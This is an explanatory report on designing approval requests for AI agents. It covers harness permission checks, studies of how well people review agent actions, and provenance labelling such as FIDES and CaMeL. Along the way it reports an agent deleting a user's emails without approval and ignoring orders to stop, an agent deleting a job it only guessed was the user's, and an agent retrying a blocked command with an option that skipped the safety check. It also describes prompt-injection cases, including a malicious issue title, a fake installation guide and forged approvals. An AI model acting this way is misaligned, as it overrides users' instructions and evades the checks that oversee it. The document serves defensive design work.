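# Designing approval requests that let a person judge an AI agent's action

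## What happens when an AI agent asks for approval

An approval request pauses an AI agent before it acts. Software shows a person the proposed action, which runs only if the person allows it. Agents now send messages, change files and spend money for their users, and a few of these actions would do damage. Approval requests are meant to stop those few without delaying the rest.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine large language models, the models behind chatbots, with other software to call and run external tools. The model itself only produces text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, which names a single operation and gives its details, in this case the recipient, subject and message. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the call, checks it, shows an approval request if one is required, and runs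 the call if the rules or the person allow it. The reviewer is whoever answers the request, often the agent's own user, though an organisation may give the job to an employee.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the month's invoices. The model reads the mailbox, finds a bill from a plumber and writes a tool call to pay $480 to the account number on the bill. No money moves until the harness acts on the call.

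The harness first checks the call against its standing rules, which allow, forbid or require approval for whole classes of actions. Here the rules might let the agent look up a balance without asking, forbid transfers abroad, and require approval for any other payment. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, works similarly. Its Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, and a deny rule blocks its action in every mode. Manual mode used to be the usual starting mode, but in current versions interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the person's place.

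The payment falls under an "ask" rule, so the harness holds the call and shows the reviewer a request. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes this stage in detail for shell commands. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and works through their mail, calendar and chat apps. Its harness sends the request to the user's control screen or chat app, where the choices can include allow once, allow always and deny. If it can't reach a screen where someone could answer, it refuses the command by default. Claude Code likewise denies calls that need approval when it runs in Manual mode with nobody at the keyboard, unless the user has set up a rule or a program to approve them.

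A reviewer may take minutes or hours to answer, and the action under review can change in that time. An agent might get approval to run a harmless script and then rewrite the script. OpenClaw's harness therefore stores the command, the folder it will run in and the session it belongs to when it creates the request, and it rejects the run if any of these later change. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, if the command runs a script, the harness also records a fingerprint of the file's contents and refuses to run the file if they have changed. OpenClaw describes this protection as best-effort. If the harness cannot work out which file a command depends on, it refuses the command. Approval to pay the plumber's bill would similarly cover only one amount and one account number.

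If the person approves the call, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model. If the person refuses, the harness returns a message that the call did not run. The agent may then ask the user what to do, drop the step or propose another way to reach the same goal. The harness has to check every such retry as a new call, because the agent may be trying to get around a block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose command to release software failed an automatic safety check. The agent then tried the command again with an option that skipped the check.

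### Why the pause must sit outside the model

A user can try to get the same pause with less effort by telling the agent to ask first. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, did this with OpenClaw in February 2026. She told the agent to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the agent started deleting emails from her real inbox without waiting for her approval.

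Yue sent the agent a series of chat messages ordering it to stop, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the messages, screenshots of which she posted. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that had close to 10 million views, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). Windows Central reports that she lost hundreds of emails, while a speaker at the conference Ahmed covered said she lost the entire inbox.

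Yue's explanation was compaction, in which the agent's software compresses the earlier part of a long session because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. She had also gone through the agent's configuration files beforehand to delete every instruction to be proactive, but she said she might have missed something.

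The weakness is the same on either account. The order to wait was only text in the model's context, and evidently no software held back the delete calls when that text dropped out or lost its force. Her orders to stop were also text, and the agent stopped only when its process was ended, which required nothing of the model. The agent's later apology said it had saved the rule to memory as a hard rule, but a line in a memory file is also just text for the model to read. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident as a sign that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

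A check in the harness inspects the call itself, so it does not depend on what the model has retained from the conversation. A rule to ask before deleting mail would therefore have held the first deletion. Not all designs use such a check. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions and classified how the permissions are enforced. Their categories range from no enforcement, which relies on the agent's best effort to comply, to a second AI model that judges each action, to ordinary program code and decisions by the user. Twelve of the 21 systems use ordinary code or the user's own decision, which Michael and Roesner class as deterministic enforcement and consider more predictable than a model's judgement.

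Enforcement in code has gaps of its own. OpenClaw's rules sort calls by the name of the tool and not by its effects, so a user who forbids the file-writing tool but allows shell commands has not stopped the agent from changing files, since a shell command can do that too. The check must also be switched on. In May 2026 the default that OpenClaw documented for a setup with one trusted user was to run shell commands with no approval prompt at all, a choice that the project called intentional. (Yue's settings in February may have been different.)

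### The four outcomes of a decision

Once the harness holds a call, the result depends on the reviewer. A request is harmful here if the reviewer ought to refuse it, and safe if the reviewer ought to approve it. The reviewer can refuse a harmful request, approve a harmful one, approve a safe one or refuse a safe one.

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of safe requests that the reviewer approves. Both are necessary because a reviewer who refuses every request has an unsafe approval rate of zero but also blocks every safe action the agent asks to take.

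In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. The reviewer refuses 60% of the harmful requests and 5% of the safe ones, so the unsafe approval rate is 40% and the legitimate approval rate is 95%.

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Safe requests | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |

The reviewer stops three harmful actions and lets two through, but also refuses about 50 actions that the user wanted, so only about one refusal in 18 prevents harm. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because this reviewer is right about 948 times in 1,000, while someone who approved every request without looking would be right 995 times and stop none of the harmful actions.

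The percentages in the example are plausible. When Yan had people without a software background decide on every action of a simulated agent, they blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and approved 94.1% of those the task required. But 7 of the 18 actions in that study went beyond the task, compared with 1 in 200 in the example, and people may well look harder for such actions when they see one every few minutes.

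Requests in the same cell of the table can also differ in their consequences. One of Yan's unwanted actions was buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents includes an attempt to alter the structure or contents of a live database and the upload of an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Each would count as one harmful request. Refusing a safe request usually leads to a delay or a second attempt, while approving a harmful one can lose anything from a few dollars to data that nobody can restore.

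It is also not always obvious which row a request belongs in. Yan counted any action the assigned task did not call for as unwanted, including a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants were happy to allow. A user's preferences are a different standard, since someone may want the agent to ask before it books a taxi even when the task plainly requires one.

### What the reviewer needs in order to decide

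In the plumber's bill example, the request "Pay $480 to account 20417735" is accurate, but the reviewer cannot tell whether to approve it without knowing where the account number came from, what will happen after the money is sent, and whether there is time to find out.

A request's provenance is where the request and the data in it came from. The account number may have come from the user's saved contacts, or from an email sent by a stranger posing as the plumber. The email might even tell the agent to pay at once and use the new account. This is prompt injection, in which text in material the agent reads steers it away from its user's instructions. Krebs on Security describes a case from January 2026 in which an attacker filed a problem report with the makers of Cline, a coding assistant. An AI agent was sorting the reports, and the title of this one contained an instruction to install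 a certain package. The attack also relied on several other weaknesses, and it ended with unauthorised copies of OpenClaw on thousands of machines.

An agent can overreach, or go beyond the task the user assigned, without an attacker's involvement, and overreach often looks like diligence. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. A reviewer who saw only the job's identifier would have had little reason to object. The reviewer would have had a reason if the request had also shown the user's words and noted that the agent chose the job because its name was similar.

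The consequence of an action is what changes in the world if it runs, for whom, and whether anyone can undo it. Tool calls convey this poorly. Yan points out that the technical names of tools don't express effects such as spending or publishing. Yan also notes that under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, no central authority verifies that a tool's description covers everything the tool does. The agent's own account can also be wrong. Anthropic lists honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, among the reasons agents take dangerous actions. A reviewer who relies on the agent's description of such an action will make the same mistake.

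Neither kind of information helps a person who does not look at it. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, as approval requests do, since nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue" among Claude Code users, who over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Unlike habituation, it can affect even the first request if the agent seems competent.

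Even a reviewer free of both has an attention budget, the number of requests one person can examine properly in a given time. That number depends on the time and effort it takes to check a claim instead of trusting it. In the example, five of the 1,000 requests deserve a refusal. Reviewing all 1,000 takes more than eight hours at thirty seconds each. If checking each one properly means spending five minutes finding last year's invoice and comparing account numbers, it takes 83 hours.

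## How well people judge agents' requests today

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on whether people refuse dangerous requests, from an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. It uses the experiment to argue for asking users less often and having a model review each action instead, which Anthropic calls auto mode.

A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the words on the screen had changed.

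The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode, the automated reviewer, blocked 937 of them (89%). People therefore approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode approved about 11%. Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
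|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The results suggest that a person will catch little of what the software misses. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only about 5% of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

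Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation for the drop, but differences between testers may also contribute. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the testers who got through 50 requests may include more who click quickly.

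### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement of the product change that the study supports. Its design therefore deserves close scrutiny, and two of the design's features matter a good deal.

The testers had none of their own code at risk, and someone who knows that an environment exists only for a study may reasonably care less about what happens to it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of the software practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said that in their ordinary work they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore reflect a judgement that nothing important was at risk. But people who know that they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

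Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode or the testers wrongly blocked safe commands. The closest figure in the announcement is from the payroll company Gusto, where auto mode blocked at least one command in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as a sign that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but it doesn't say how many of the blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

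The 13.6% figure probably won't carry over to other settings. Participants in Yan's study blocked a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did, though they encountered such actions far more often. Even so, the result for Anthropic's testers would need a large correction to become a good one. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on), but its experiment gives little reason to think that an ordinary approval request is enough for that review.

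### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users approve individual requests by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The concession matters because good judgement would also produce a high approval rate. If one request in 200 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests. The 3% that users reject could include every harmful request or none. The experiment with the swapped command makes Anthropic's reading the more likely one, because those testers also approved most of the requests they should have refused.

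The 39% is harder to interpret, because people reject plans for reasons that have little to do with danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while a coding agent is working. The most common reason (65%) was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Just over half stepped in because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and about as many because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

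A plan is the natural place to object to a misunderstanding or a clumsy approach. It comes before the work starts and describes the whole job, while a request to run one command shows a small piece of it. A user who rejects a plan may only want a different second step. So the 39% is good evidence that users read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a harmful step in one.

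Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or hurry. Their interviewees described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when a deadline was close. Software that learns from past answers could wrongly treat these approvals as a settled wish to allow such actions. Users also look for ways to avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

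### How developers decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at one part of the request, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). One interviewee felt that close reading defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

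Since nobody can study every request, people rely on rules of thumb. Most look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at anything unexpected (63.6%). Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access. Two thirds are less likely to approve an action that doesn't fit the task, and more than half would never give an agent administrator rights over the machine. One interviewee, whose agent asked to delete the whole C drive, said he would ask why and, if the deletion was justified, would rather do it himself.

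These rules are sensible and direct attention to where mistakes do the most harm, but they work less well when a harmful action looks ordinary. For example, a payment to a changed account number is an expected kind of action that fits the task, so neither surprise nor poor fit would prompt a closer look. People also apply the rules less strictly than they think they should. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

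Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve each of seven kinds of action without close review. The share who said they often do ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for reaching the internet or connected services, and 64% said they often do for at least one of the seven. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received.

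Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show what caused these differences. People who approve freely may run into more incidents, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

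Both surveys rely on self-reports. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions. Anthropic tested different people under different conditions, so its 13.6% result does not directly test that claim, but the gap between the two numbers is a good reason not to treat self-reports as a measure of performance.

### Approving an action is a different job from checking finished work

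A developer reviewing an agent's code can reread the changes line by line, run them, and return to them later. To answer an approval request, the developer has to predict an action's effects in the middle of other work, and those effects may never appear in the code. For example, if the agent reads a file full of passwords, the program it delivers will show no trace of that.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not reliably take the same care when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kind of action without close review. Among less careful code reviewers the figure was 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to skip close review for four of the riskier kinds of action, including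 destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a line-by-line comparison gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

Checking finished work is hard too, even with time and tools. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed a supplied check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functionality.

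Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts. One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight to explain the failures. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

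In 34 of the 43 attempts that missed the defect, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 attempts, so inactivity was not the main problem. But only 40 attempts included a check aimed at a risk in the task's own requirements, and only 35 produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, the participant had the evidence on screen but did not recognize what it meant.

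Reviewers' activity is a poor measure of their judgement. Gaze data from smart glasses and heart and breathing data from a watch did not reliably separate participants who caught the defect from those who missed it. Time was more informative, with successful attempts averaging 10.8 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference may not replicate.

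People reviewing an approval request rarely get ten minutes or a chance to run a test, which makes their job harder than this task. It can also be easier, because a command to delete a database looks more obviously dangerous than a missing refund. In both cases, reviewers can be busy and sure of themselves without having checked what matters.

### Watching an agent at work

Some products let a person follow the agent step by step and intervene. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. For the overseen tasks, they watched recordings of the agent and could pause them. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping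 ahead counted as disagreement.

Oversight appeared to help. Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but their results show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Much of the gain came from caution, as participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task counted as avoiding the manipulation, and the study did not measure how often people stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

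The agent was also responsible for much of this success. When Tang and colleagues had earlier tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The people overseeing it did worst on those same five.

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
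| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |

On the other 11 manipulations, people overseeing Operator avoided the trap at least 90% of the time. So the agent did well where it could manage alone, but people struggled with the decisions it would pass to them. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the individual results are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that a design that sends difficult cases to a reviewer can't assume the reviewer will get them right.

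People also noticed less when they watched an agent work. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, in which participants followed the agent's chosen path and ignored the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." An approval request that shows only the agent's choice may narrow attention in the same way.

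### When the agent itself is compromised

The agents in these studies made mistakes or met manipulative pages. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker has turned the agent against its user. They built a platform called HAT-Lab with nine realistic scenarios, including choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report, comparing travel options and answering email. Each of the 303 participants worked through three scenarios with a compromised agent, in a session of about 40 minutes.

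Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, then checked whether the person could describe what had gone wrong. Participants mostly judged the agent's output and did not answer approval requests, so the study is better evidence of whether people suspect an agent than of whether they would refuse a particular action.

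The group that saw only a general disclaimer at the start noticed attacks at a rate of 8.6%. Li and colleagues describe this as a share of participants, but the numbers fit a share of tasks. The group's 183 members did three tasks each, and 47 of 549 tasks is 8.6%, while no whole number of people out of 183 gives that figure. On either reading, most attacks went unnoticed. Across all groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. Even in the medical scenario, which participants rated the most serious, the rate of noticing was only 7.3%.

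Expertise did not help people notice attacks. With only the disclaimer, people with advanced technical expertise noticed 14 of 207 attacks (6.8%) and other users noticed 33 of 342 (9.6%). In one of the coding scenarios, the experts noticed none. Li and colleagues argue that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces and assume its process is sound. That may be right, but chance could easily produce the overall gap. Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite for defects in code, where advanced programmers fixed 57.1% and beginners 16.7%. One plausible explanation is that skill helps people find faults in the work they are inspecting, but helps much less when someone has tampered with the agent's sources or instructions.

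Participants who noticed an attack had started out with less trust in AI systems than those who didn't. Participants' confidence in their own ability to spot problems made no measurable difference to whether they noticed.

Li and colleagues also compared the opening disclaimer with two stronger warnings. A reminder beside every response raised the rate at which people noticed attacks to 20.0%, and an alert that stopped work when the output was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. The share of attacks that people could also explain appears to have risen from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert.

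These gains call for some caution. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned about 100 people to each warning, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the groups may not be comparable. The alert also showed participants when to be suspicious, and a real system would first have to detect that moment. Because every agent in the study was compromised, we can't tell how often the warnings would make people suspect an uncompromised one. Some participants who missed the attack even trusted the agent more afterward because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system.

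The alert's effect also varied widely between tasks. Noticing rose from 9.8% to 50% in the web search scenario and from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel and from 9.3% to 15% for email. These figures are rough because only about 20 people saw the alert in each scenario. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person can quickly check the format of a letter or a search result, but comparing travel options or deciding whether an email is genuine takes detailed work, which the alert did not shorten.

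## Showing where a request came from

The alert that Li and colleagues tested gave people a reason to be suspicious, but they still had to find the problem themselves. Showing where each part of a request came from can shorten that search. When an agent asks to pay a plumber, the decision to pay may come from the user, the amount from an emailed bill and the account number from a different email. A reviewer who can see these sources knows to check the account number first.

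### Five possible origins

A proposed action can come from the user's instruction, an organisation's rule, material the agent read, the agent's own inference or another agent. The reviewer needs to see different information for each source.

If the action carries out an instruction, the request should quote the user's exact words. The approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) does this so that reviewers don't have to rely on their memory of what they asked for. But a quotation can hide the fact that part of the action came from someone else. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a guide in a fake repository, and the commands in it install malware. The reviewer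 needs to know that the user asked for an installation and that a stranger wrote the commands.

An organisation's rule can prompt an agent to act, as when company policy is to archive paid invoices, or only to pause for approval. A reviewer who confuses the two may think the company has already approved a payment that it only wants someone to check. The request should include the text of the rule and show who set it and whether it prompted the action or only the pause.

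The alert that Kim and colleagues designed is a good model for presenting material the agent read. It shows the raw content, the tool that fetched it, details such as the web address or the file's owner, and the exact place where the agent will use it. It also distinguishes material that only fills in a detail, such as the body of an email, from material the agent will treat as instructions. Material treated as instructions is usually more dangerous because it can change what the agent does next.

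An inference, such as the agent's choice of which job to delete in the "cancel my job" case, has no source document. The request should mark it as the agent's guess and list the facts the agent based it on.

Another agent is rarely the real origin of a request, since something must have prompted that agent too. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) studied a chain of four agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. In one attack, the chain retrieved a document containing a forged approval. "Requested by the validator" would be a poor description of an action that began with that document. The reviewer needs to be able to trace the request back to the document, and real approvals should be recorded outside the text that agents pass to one another.

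### How a trust label works

To show any of this, the harness has to track where data came from. Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, does this by labeling data and using the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

In the simplest scheme, the harness labels each item of data trusted (T) or untrusted (U) when it enters. The user's messages and the developer's instructions normally start as trusted, while a web page or an email from outside starts as untrusted. One tool result can carry several labels, so the harness might label an email's arrival time trusted but its text untrusted.

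The harness then updates the labels as the agent works. If the agent produces z from x and y, the label of z is the "join" of the other two:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U.

A result is trusted only if all of its inputs are trusted, so a summary of nine trusted messages and one untrusted message is untrusted.

Finally, the harness checks the labels before a tool call runs. The call has one label for the decision to make it and another for each argument (a detail such as a recipient or an amount). A policy sets the minimum label for each. For sending a message, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring the decision and the recipient to be trusted but allowing untrusted text, because a user may well want to send someone the results of a web search. If any label is below its minimum, the harness blocks the call or refers it to a person.

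FIDES also tracks secrecy by labeling each piece of data with the people who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a text that draws on both.

Once a language model has read an untrusted email, anything it writes may reflect that email, so every later decision becomes untrusted too. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted results in variables. The main model sees only a variable's name, such as #read_emails_0, and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading the email, a second model with no access to tools, called a quarantined model, reads it. FIDES stores that model's answer in another variable, which is still untrusted.

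FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, when its policy checks were on. Without those checks, practical attacks got through every design in the comparison, including FIDES, so the labels only protect users if the harness acts on them.

CaMeL, a system from another research group, separates the plan from the data more strictly than FIDES does. Its planner writes the plan as program code. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that nothing the tools return during the task can change that plan, so an email can't add a step. However, CaMeL cannot handle a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", where the right steps depend on the list's contents. In such cases, FIDES lets the main model open a variable and read it, but treats everything the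 model decides afterwards as untrusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, notes that CaMeL also restricts how outside data can influence an agent's behaviour. This restriction matters because a fixed plan to "pay the number on the bill" would still pay a fraudster if the number were false.

### Two identical payment requests

Suppose the user writes "Pay the plumber's bill", and the agent proposes to pay $480 to account 20417735. The tool call is identical whether the agent found the account number in the user's address book or in an email that arrived this morning.

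In both versions of the call, the main model has received only the user's message and the names of some variables, so the decision to pay is trusted. The amount is untrusted because a quarantined model extracted it from the emailed bill. The account number is trusted if it came from the address book, but not if it came from the email. A policy modelled on the rule for messages would require a trusted decision and a trusted account number. It might accept an untrusted amount up to a limit, since otherwise the agent could never pay a bill it had received. Only the call that uses the account number from the address book would pass.

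If the user has also asked to approve every payment, both calls reach the reviewer. The harness could then use its records to show the following:

| | Number from the address book | Number from the email |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay $480 to account 20417735 | Pay $480 to account 20417735 |
| Your instruction | "Pay the plumber's bill" | "Pay the plumber's bill" |
| Source of the amount | Bill emailed to you today | Bill emailed to you today |
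| Source of the account number | Your address book, where you entered it in March 2024 | Email received today from an address you have not dealt with before |

The second request would be even more useful if the harness looked up the plumber in the address book and added that the number there is different. This would save the reviewer most of the five minutes it takes to find last year's invoice.

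An untrusted label shows the reviewer what to confirm, ideally by calling the plumber on a number they already have. The new account may be legitimate, since plumbers do change banks. A trusted label doesn't guarantee safety either. If the agent copied an account number from a stranger's email into the address book last week, a harness that trusts the whole address book will now present that number as if the user had entered it. To prevent this, the harness has to keep the label attached to the number after the task ends. *SPA* (2026) describes a design that does this for agents that keep data between tasks. A later section covers the further problems of tracking a file through many changes.

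### Why the agent's explanation is not evidence

An agent could state where a request came from, with a line such as "You asked me to use this account." But the model writes that line from the same context that produced the payment, so an email that can alter the payment can also alter the explanation.

The model may also be mistaken about who said what. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this with 212 templates, each containing the same command to send a file to an outsider. The researchers placed the templates in web pages, had an agent summarise the pages, and measured "Userness", which is roughly how closely the model's internal representation of the command resembled that of a real user's message. Templates that declared the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 attempts to hijack the agent, Userness also predicted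 which would succeed, even among the templates with that declaration. A model that mistakes the command for a user's message could name the user as its source without intending to deceive.

The evidence therefore has to come from software that records what happened. Hossain and colleagues built a recorder that captures the agent's calls, with their arguments and effects, and never uses the agent's description of them. Kolluri and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker cannot change labels by writing a persuasive email.

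A request that quotes the email to show where the number came from also exposes the reviewer to the attacker's words, which may include "our accounts team has verified this change". The quotation should therefore look clearly different from the facts that the harness supplies.

### When nearly everything is untrusted

The harness has a record of what the model read, but not of which parts affected its answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and says that, for now, the only safe assumption is that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. If an agent reads forty emails to find one bill and then proposes a dentist's appointment, the appointment is labeled with forty sources, most of them irrelevant. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels from inputs that did not contribute to the output.

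Label creep makes the reviewer's job harder. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their strictest policy, which treats all data as untrusted and every tool as sensitive, would raise alerts so often that the agent would be much less usable. Frequent warnings also become less informative. Many companies tag incoming email as "external", but the tag barely helps a salesperson judge a particular message, because nearly all of their mail comes from outside.

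One remedy is to limit what untrusted data can contribute. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which a policy may accept even though it comes from an untrusted source. An attacker could still change a "no" to a "yes" but could not insert an account number.

Other researchers try to identify which inputs influenced an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the messages that influenced a response and then generates the response again from those messages alone. The system can safely drop the labels of the other messages, because the model no longer sees them. *GIF* (2026) slightly disturbs the model's internal representation of each passage and measures how much the output changes. *Sightline* also estimates which inputs contributed, and in its tests it removed more label creep than any of seven alternatives, though its lead over one of them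 was not statistically significant. It kept the labels on almost all the inputs that carried attacks, and no attack got past a policy that relied on those labels.

Such estimates are useful, but unlike a guarantee, they can be wrong. If the software misses an email's influence on a request, the request will appear without the warning it needs.

The guarantee also has limits in practice. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces a tracker called NeuroTaint and tests it on 400 scenarios, only some of which involve outside data affecting an action. NeuroTaint missed 13 real cases and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. NeuroTaint's developers also built the test, so its lead may be smaller on other tests. FIDES is cautious by design, so its false alarms are expected. Its misses are more worrying, and they include data that the agent reused in a later session and harmful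 content from sources that FIDES trusted.

*APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels but changes what happens when a call fails the check. Its harness works out which approved steps would make the call acceptable, using a list of what each workflow requires and who has authority over it. For the plumber, that might mean confirming the new number with whoever maintains the company's supplier list, who can judge it better than the person who started the task.

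Users can also reduce the number of alerts themselves. The design by Kim and colleagues lets them trust a source once, always or never, and applies the answer to later data with the same recorded details. Choosing "always" is risky for payments, because a user who always trusts a plumber's email address also trusts messages from anyone who breaks into the plumber's mailbox.

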